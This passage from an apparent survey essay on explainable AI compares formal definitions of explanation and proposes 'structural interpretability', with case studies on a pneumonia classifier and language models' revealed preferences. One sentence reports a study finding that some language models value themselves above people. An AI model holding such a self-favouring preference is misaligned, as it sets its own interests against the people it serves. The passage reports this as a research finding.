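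The revised definition excludes a lot, including any explanation that is wrong. By this definition, a mechanic who honestly misdiagnoses a fault hasn't given an explanation, although most people would say the mechanic had given a wrong one. Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation doesn't strictly have to be correct, but they require correctness because false explanations are undesirable. They also recognize that a model of the surroundings, such as the traffic at a junction, can't be completely correct. They require understanding to be measurable but don't choose a measure. The definition is more useful as a list of what a designer must specify than as a test of existing systems.

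### Should definitions come before methods?

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start by asking what information people need, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would next analyze the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right answer. They would leave improvements such as robustness until last. This reverses the usual order, in which someone designs an algorithm and then looks for uses.

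Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar case and discuss several objections to it. One is that the field may be too young, so theorists would waste their time on methods that ought to be abandoned. Another is that new methods give practitioners something to use now. A third is that useful methods in deep learning came long before the theory, so agreement about explanations might emerge in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether predictions were improving. They argue that explainable AI has no comparable measure, so new methods may just add to the confusion.

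This answer is persuasive, but formal properties have not protected the field from mistakes so far. Researchers often justified SHAP and Integrated Gradients by noting that they are complete and linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved their theorem about those properties. Haufe and colleagues similarly object that existing axioms are sensible checks but don't define a correct explanation. A definition helps only if it formalizes the question that someone wants answered. Counterfactual explanations do this fairly well, and Moshkovitz and colleagues use them as a model for other work.

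Precise definitions are also useful because people can refute them. Because earlier researchers had defined causal abstraction exactly, Sutter and colleagues could show that the unrestricted version is empty. Nobody could prove a similar theorem about a method whose only stated aim is "insight".

Some researchers object that understanding happens in people, so no property of a model or a formula can guarantee it. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that an explanation is valuable only if its recipients can understand and use it, and they want more experiments with users. Haufe and colleagues reply that people are unreliable judges of whether an explanation is correct. They cite a study in which explanations changed how readily people accepted an AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. People may also reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern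 that experts don't know about.

Both sides can be right, because correctness and understanding need different tests. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their debts had been €2,000 lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this statement. Finding out whether the applicant wrongly takes it as a promise of a loan next year requires an experiment. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Moshkovitz and colleagues would let automatic measures replace some experiments only after tests with people have shown that the measures work. Haufe and colleagues point out that no proof can show that a formal problem matches what people wanted to know, so the developers still have to ask them.

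The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | Object explained | Question answered | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic with an interpretation | A model, or one output | Any clearly stated question | The link between number and question is clear | No formal test of whether the link is clear |
| Counterfactual explanation | One output | What is the smallest change that would alter it? | The change alters the model's output | The change may be impossible, or have no effect on the real outcome |
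| Shapley value | One output | How much of the difference from the average does each input get? | The shares add up to the difference | Can't show in general whether raising an input raises the output |
| Statistical association property | Scores for inputs | Which inputs are associated with the target? | Every input with a non-zero score is | Excludes inputs that are informative only in combination |
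| Sufficient reason | One output | Which inputs settle it? | Changing the other inputs can't alter it | Often not unique, and the smallest can be very hard to find |
| Targeted robustness | One output and one alternative | Which inputs can change slightly without favouring the alternative? | A proof for the chosen inputs and size of change | Doesn't cover other inputs, classes or larger changes |
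| Causal abstraction | A network's internal calculation | Which algorithm does it carry out? | Interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects | With unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm fits |
| Circuit with zero error | Part of a network | Which part can reproduce the behaviour? | Same outputs as the network on the inputs tested | Many circuits can qualify |
| Value for a decision | Information given to a decision-maker | How much could it improve the decision? | An upper limit on the gain | Information unrelated to the model also counts |
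| Targeted summary for a regulator | A lender's model | Does it conflict with the regulator's aims? | Can do better than allowing only simple models | The regulator must know where the conflict lies |
| Merry's test | A whole model | What does each part do, and how do the parts combine? | Evidence for every part and combination | Depends on what the audience accepts |
| Leue's revised definition | A system or part of its behaviour | Whatever the target group needs to understand | Correct information that measurably helps | Gives no measure of understanding |

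## Could structural interpretability be a formal target for explainable AI?

None of the definitions in the last table involves explaining a system's behaviour by its goals and beliefs. Igami never defined structural interpretability formally, so any formal definition is a reconstruction. A reasonable one has five requirements, drawn from how economists build and criticise structural models.

### Five requirements

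An account of a system is structurally interpretable if it provides:

1. named primitives, which are payoffs, beliefs and constraints that have a meaning outside the model
2. a decision rule that derives behaviour from them
3. a statement of which primitives the data identify and which the researcher has assumed
4. a list of interventions under which the primitives should stay fixed
5. a successful prediction for one of those interventions, made without fitting the model to data from it

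Let θ be the primitives, e the environment (the options, prices and rules), and B(θ, e) the behaviour that the decision rule derives from them. A researcher fits θ to records from one environment, e₀, and claims that, with the same θ, B(θ, e) matches actual behaviour in every environment on a list. To test this, someone picks another environment from the list, e₁, calculates B(θ, e₁) and compares it with the behaviour observed there. If several values of θ fit the records, the test is still possible as long as they all give the same B(θ, e₁).

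The ferry company's account of its travellers could meet the first four requirements. It would meet the fifth if the company opened the route from the second town, charged €14 and carried about 200 passengers a day.

The last two requirements matter most. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts gives a person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. It has a payoff and a decision rule, and a researcher could truthfully add that the data identify nothing more. But it can't predict what the person will do in a new environment until someone has observed them there. How accurate the predictions must be is a matter of choice, but a fair minimum is that they should be more accurate than those of a model without goals or beliefs fitted to the same records.

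### Bus engines, Go moves and words

Rust's model of Harold Zurcher meets four of the requirements. Its primitives are the cost of an engine, the rate at which running costs rise and the discount factor, and the Bellman equation turns them into monthly decisions. The researcher can identify the costs from the data only after fixing the discount factor and making the other assumptions that Magnac and Thesmar list. The model also includes an intervention, a change in the price of engines, that should leave the other primitives unchanged.

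But Rust had no price change to test it on. The closest he had was a difference between his two groups of buses, since engines cost more to replace in the newer group, but he estimated each group's costs separately and did not use one group to predict the other. Todd and Wolpin's model of Mexican families comes closer to meeting all five requirements. They predicted the effects of a subsidy without using data from families who received it, although the prediction was better for girls than for boys.

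AlphaGo's first policy network, which gives the probability that a strong player will make each move, does much worse. The rules of Go supply a payoff, but the network's 4.6 million weights are not beliefs or constraints, and it has no formula that derives moves from the goal of winning. The data identify the probabilities of moves in familiar positions, but these are behaviour, not primitives, and would change if players had less time to think. DeepMind tested the network on new games, which people had played under the same conditions as the training games.

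Igami still gives AlphaGo's network as an example, so his notion must be weaker. But if estimating part of a structural model is enough, almost any predictor of human behaviour qualifies. A network that predicts which advertisements people click on would qualify, for example, because it also estimates choice probabilities. AlphaGo's network is better described as the first half of a structural estimation.

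A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same logit formula. By analogy with AlphaGo, it estimates the choices of the people who wrote its training texts. But those writers had different goals, such as selling a car or comforting a friend, and no rules define what counts as winning. Igami himself considers economic interpretations more natural for board games than for language processing.

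| Requirement | Rust's bus model | AlphaGo's first policy network | Language model predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named primitives | Engine cost, running costs, discount factor | Only the payoff for winning | None |
| Decision rule | Bellman equation | None | None |
| Identification | Costs, once the discount factor is fixed | Probabilities of moves only | Probabilities of tokens only |
| Stable under listed interventions | Claimed for changes in engine prices | Not claimed | Not claimed |
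| Successful test on an intervention | None | None, only new games under the same conditions | None, only new text of the same kind |

Researchers can do better if they give a system a definite choice to make, or if they know what its training rewarded.

### A classifier that responds to incentives

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) tests whether a trained network behaves like an economic decision-maker. The network, CheXNeXt, takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The data set had 112,120 X-rays, 1.3 per cent of them labelled as pneumonia.

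Rust had to infer Zurcher's payoffs, but here the researchers knew the payoff and could change it. It is the loss function that training minimizes. For a score of a, the loss is

−w × log(a) if the patient has pneumonia
−(1 − w) × log(1 − a) if not

With w = 0.99, an error on a patient with pneumonia counts 99 times as much as an equally large error on a patient without it. Engineers often use such weights when one outcome is rare. Caplin and colleagues trained the network 400 times at each of the weights 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the predictions across runs.

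They first asked whether the network makes the best use of what it has learned. If the information in an X-ray implies a probability q of pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected loss is

score = wq / (wq + (1 − w)(1 − q))

With equal weights (w = 0.5), the best score is q. With w = 0.99, a patient whose risk is 1.3 per cent should get a score of about 0.57, and a doctor who took this score for a probability would greatly overestimate the patient's risk. Caplin and colleagues sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared the scores with the actual rates of pneumonia. The scores were close to the formula's values at every weight.

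This is good evidence because the formula has no fitted numbers, so each change of weight is a new test. The formula also gives a useful explanation of the score, which is high because the engineers gave missed cases more weight. A hospital can reverse the formula to recover the 1.3 per cent.

The researchers then asked what the network learns. In the simplest model, training selects whatever gives the lowest loss out of everything the network could learn, so a network trained with a given weight should have the lowest loss at that weight. The table shows the losses, in hundredths, after the researchers adjusted the scores to suit each weight.

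| Weight used to judge the network | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The network trained with 0.7 did best in every row, even when missed cases counted 99 times as much. The differences were less than half a per cent, but a statistical test rejected the simple model (p = 0.001).

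In their second model, learning has a cost, which the researchers call a "pseudo-cost" because it need not correspond to computing time or any other real expense. The network trained with a weight of 0.7 may have learned more because that weight puts more emphasis on patients without pneumonia, who are far more common, and so makes learning more worthwhile.

Nobody can observe a pseudo-cost, but we can still test the model by swapping the networks trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 and judging each by the other's weight. The total pseudo-cost stays the same because both networks are still in use, so if the model is right, the total loss must not fall. In units of 0.00001, one half of the swap raises the loss by 2.548 and the other lowers it by 2.529. The total rises by 0.019, so the model passes by a very small margin. When the researchers randomly resampled the data many times, the conditions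 for costly learning held in 53 per cent of the samples.

Caplin and colleagues point out that any other matching of the three networks to the three weights would have failed the test, so a pass was not guaranteed. Even so, the results are compatible with costly learning but don't strongly support it. The data only set limits on the differences between pseudo-costs, and the researchers did not use these costs to predict what a network trained with a fourth weight would learn.

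Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, draw the practical lesson from work of this kind that the weights engineers use can encourage a classifier to make the right choices but weaken its incentive to learn. By the figures in the table, a hospital that worries most about missed cases would do slightly better to train with a weight of 0.7 and adjust the scores afterwards. Feature attributions for individual X-rays would not reveal this, because it concerns the training rather than how the finished network treats one patient.

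### Do language models choose consistently?

A language model's developers do not write down a payoff for, say, a choice between two investments, so researchers who want one have to infer it from the model's answers, as economists do with people.

The oldest tests check only whether any payoff could account for a set of choices. Suppose a shopper has €10 a day for tea and coffee. On Monday tea costs €1 and coffee €2, and the shopper buys two teas and four coffees. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four teas and two coffees. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only €8, so the shopper could have bought it and had €2 left. If the shopper always prefers more to less, no fixed tastes can explain both choices.

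The general form of this test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of such choices fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies the axiom. Economists measure violations by how far the budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction. On this measure, a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1 and the tea drinker scores 0.8.

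*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yiting Chen and others gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each problem had only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. A high score can also be very easy to achieve, since a program that always spent half its money on each good would score exactly 1. The same paper reports that a 2025 study by Wen found models were much less consistent when the prompt gave them a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also warns that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

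Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and estimated what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then presented pairs of outcomes to 23 models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In their analysis, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that

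P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and report that some models valued themselves above people. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly. The retraining reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

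We can learn less from their method about whether the preferences are stable. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. They also assign each outcome a separate utility instead of deriving it from the outcome's features, so their account can't predict how a model would rank a new outcome. It could predict choices between gambles on the original 500 if a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes.

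### Risk preferences that move with the wording

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, described options by their features, as McFadden did with trains and buses. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The utility of an investment is

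U = μ − r × (μ² + σ²)

where r measures the dislike of risk. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one investment over another is κ times the difference in their utilities, so κ measures how strongly the model's choices respond to utility.

Suppose investment A returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and investment B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. Then U is 6 − 136r for A and 10 − 1,000r for B, and the two are equal when r is 4/864, or about 0.0046. A model with a higher r tends to choose A.

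All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of r between about 0.003 and 0.011. They never preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the seven models with publicly available weights, using two other wordings. One presented the options as a compact table, and the other replaced words such as "choose" and "options" with neutral alternatives. The table gives r in thousandths.

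| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Ministral 3 was the most risk-averse of all twelve models in the original wording, but only average in the others. Its estimates imply that the probability of it choosing B in the example rises from 36 to 51 per cent when the options appear in a compact table. The standard error of its original estimate is only 0.0003, because it doesn't account for changes in wording. For Llama 3.1 (8B), r changes far more, but the model's choices respond so weakly to utility that the probability of B stays between 46 and 52 per cent. Gemma 4's estimates are fairly stable.

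The order of the options also matters. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven models each pair of investments in both orders. When one investment was better in both return and risk, order never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When the models had to trade return against risk, they picked the same position both times in 14 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 42 per cent when the estimated utilities were equal. Buchanan and Foster removed the average effect of order from their estimates of r, but someone who asks a question once gets an answer that still includes it.

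Adding a third investment that was worse than both others often changed the odds between the original two. McFadden's formula doesn't allow this if each option's utility depends only on that option. But a language model computes its scores from the whole prompt, so a new option can change all of them. Two models from 2026 still showed this effect. On an index where 1 would mean no change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 and Gemma 4 scored 0.12.

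The small Llama model had the best score, 0.92, but this may partly reflect its weak preferences. When Buchanan and Foster retrained copies of it to respond four times as strongly to utility, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

They also let four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before choosing, and the effect of order grew in all four. Larger models that reason more extensively might behave differently, and the main results concern only immediate, one-letter answers.

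Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then estimated r from pairs of investments absent from its training data. With a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but their published standard errors put both targets outside. The estimates are still close, so the method can recover a preference when researchers know what it should be. The training also penalised the model for responding to the order of the options or to an inferior third one. Afterwards the model treated two identical investments almost equally, whichever came first. The index for a third option improved only slightly with the lower target, from 0.92 to 0.95, and fell to 0.80 with the higher one.

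This work names its primitives, states a decision rule and explains what the data identify. For example, r can be calculated from sampled choices without knowing how much randomness the provider adds to the model's answers, but κ can't. Giving the model new pairs of investments is also a modest intervention. However, r changed for several models when only the wording changed, although it should have stayed fixed.

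### Whose preferences are they?

Suppose a language model recommends the safer investment. It may have learned to imitate what people write about money, which may mostly advise caution. Its developer may have rewarded cautious answers during training. Or the model may be risk-averse in general, which would also affect its choices in other tasks. These explanations can overlap, and each could produce the same answers to a questionnaire.

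Mazeika and colleagues argue that models may develop utilities that neither simply mirror their training data nor follow simple rewards. Consistent preferences can't establish this, because a model could also get them from the people who wrote its training texts or from its trainers, if they were consistent themselves. Researchers could learn more by changing one influence at a time. Buchanan and Foster changed the training and moved the small Llama model's risk aversion from 0.009 to almost zero. This shows that trainers can determine the preference, but not where the original 0.009 came from. To test the writers' influence, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with cautious financial advice in its texts and one without.

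It is reasonable to attribute a preference to the system itself if it persists when the wording, the role and the task change. Gemma 4's risk aversion persisted through two changes of wording, which is only a small part of this test, but Ministral's did not. Role prompts make attribution harder, because a model told to be an economist may be portraying how economists choose.

The answer is clearer in the pneumonia study, where the engineers chose the payoff, the network estimated the probabilities, and the pseudo-cost describes the training procedure. "The network wanted to avoid missing cases" is therefore shorthand for a decision the engineers made.

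### Objections

Many AI systems don't appear to decide anything. A program that sharpens photographs has no obvious options or beliefs. In the pneumonia study, treating a loss function as a payoff correctly predicted how the scores would change with the weights, which partly answers this objection. But people can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. We can say that a thermostat set to 20 degrees "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but this predicts nothing beyond the rule "heat when the room is below 20". If attributing a goal to a system has to improve predictions about interventions, many systems will have no useful structural account. Structural interpretability could then be a target for systems that make choices, but not for explainable AI as a whole.

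A good fit also doesn't reveal a system's internal calculations. Caplin and colleagues accept this, describing their approach as "as if", not "as is". They adopt it because modern networks are too complicated to analyse in full. A hospital can use it to learn how the scores would respond to new weights, but not whether the network relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray.

Buchanan and Foster may seem to go deeper, because they read the scores inside the models with public weights and treat them as utilities. But when a model samples its answers in the standard way,

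score of A − score of B = log(P(A) / P(B))

The scores therefore give the exact choice probabilities without repeated questions, but they don't show how the network arrived at them. Researchers could add a sixth requirement, that particular internal numbers correspond to the primitives and that replacing those numbers changes the system's choices as the decision rule predicts. A natural place to start would be the internal representations of utility that Mazeika and colleagues report in language models. This requirement would bring in the main difficulty of causal abstraction, because researchers would have to decide how complicated the correspondence may be.

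A correct structural account may also mean nothing to the person who needs it. Caplin and colleagues cite Athey's view that structural models are naturally interpretable, and add that such models can be easier to interpret than a simpler model with no economic meaning. That is plausible for economists, but few savers would learn anything from being told that risk aversion is 0.0045.

Researchers can translate the number into a choice between investments. A model with this level of risk aversion would choose an investment with a standard deviation of 30 over one that returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 only if the riskier one returned at least 9.9 per cent. Many people would still need to learn what a standard deviation is. To test the translation, researchers could show it to savers and ask them which investments the assistant will recommend. They would also have to check the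 figure against the assistant's real choices, because savers could understand it perfectly even if it were wrong.
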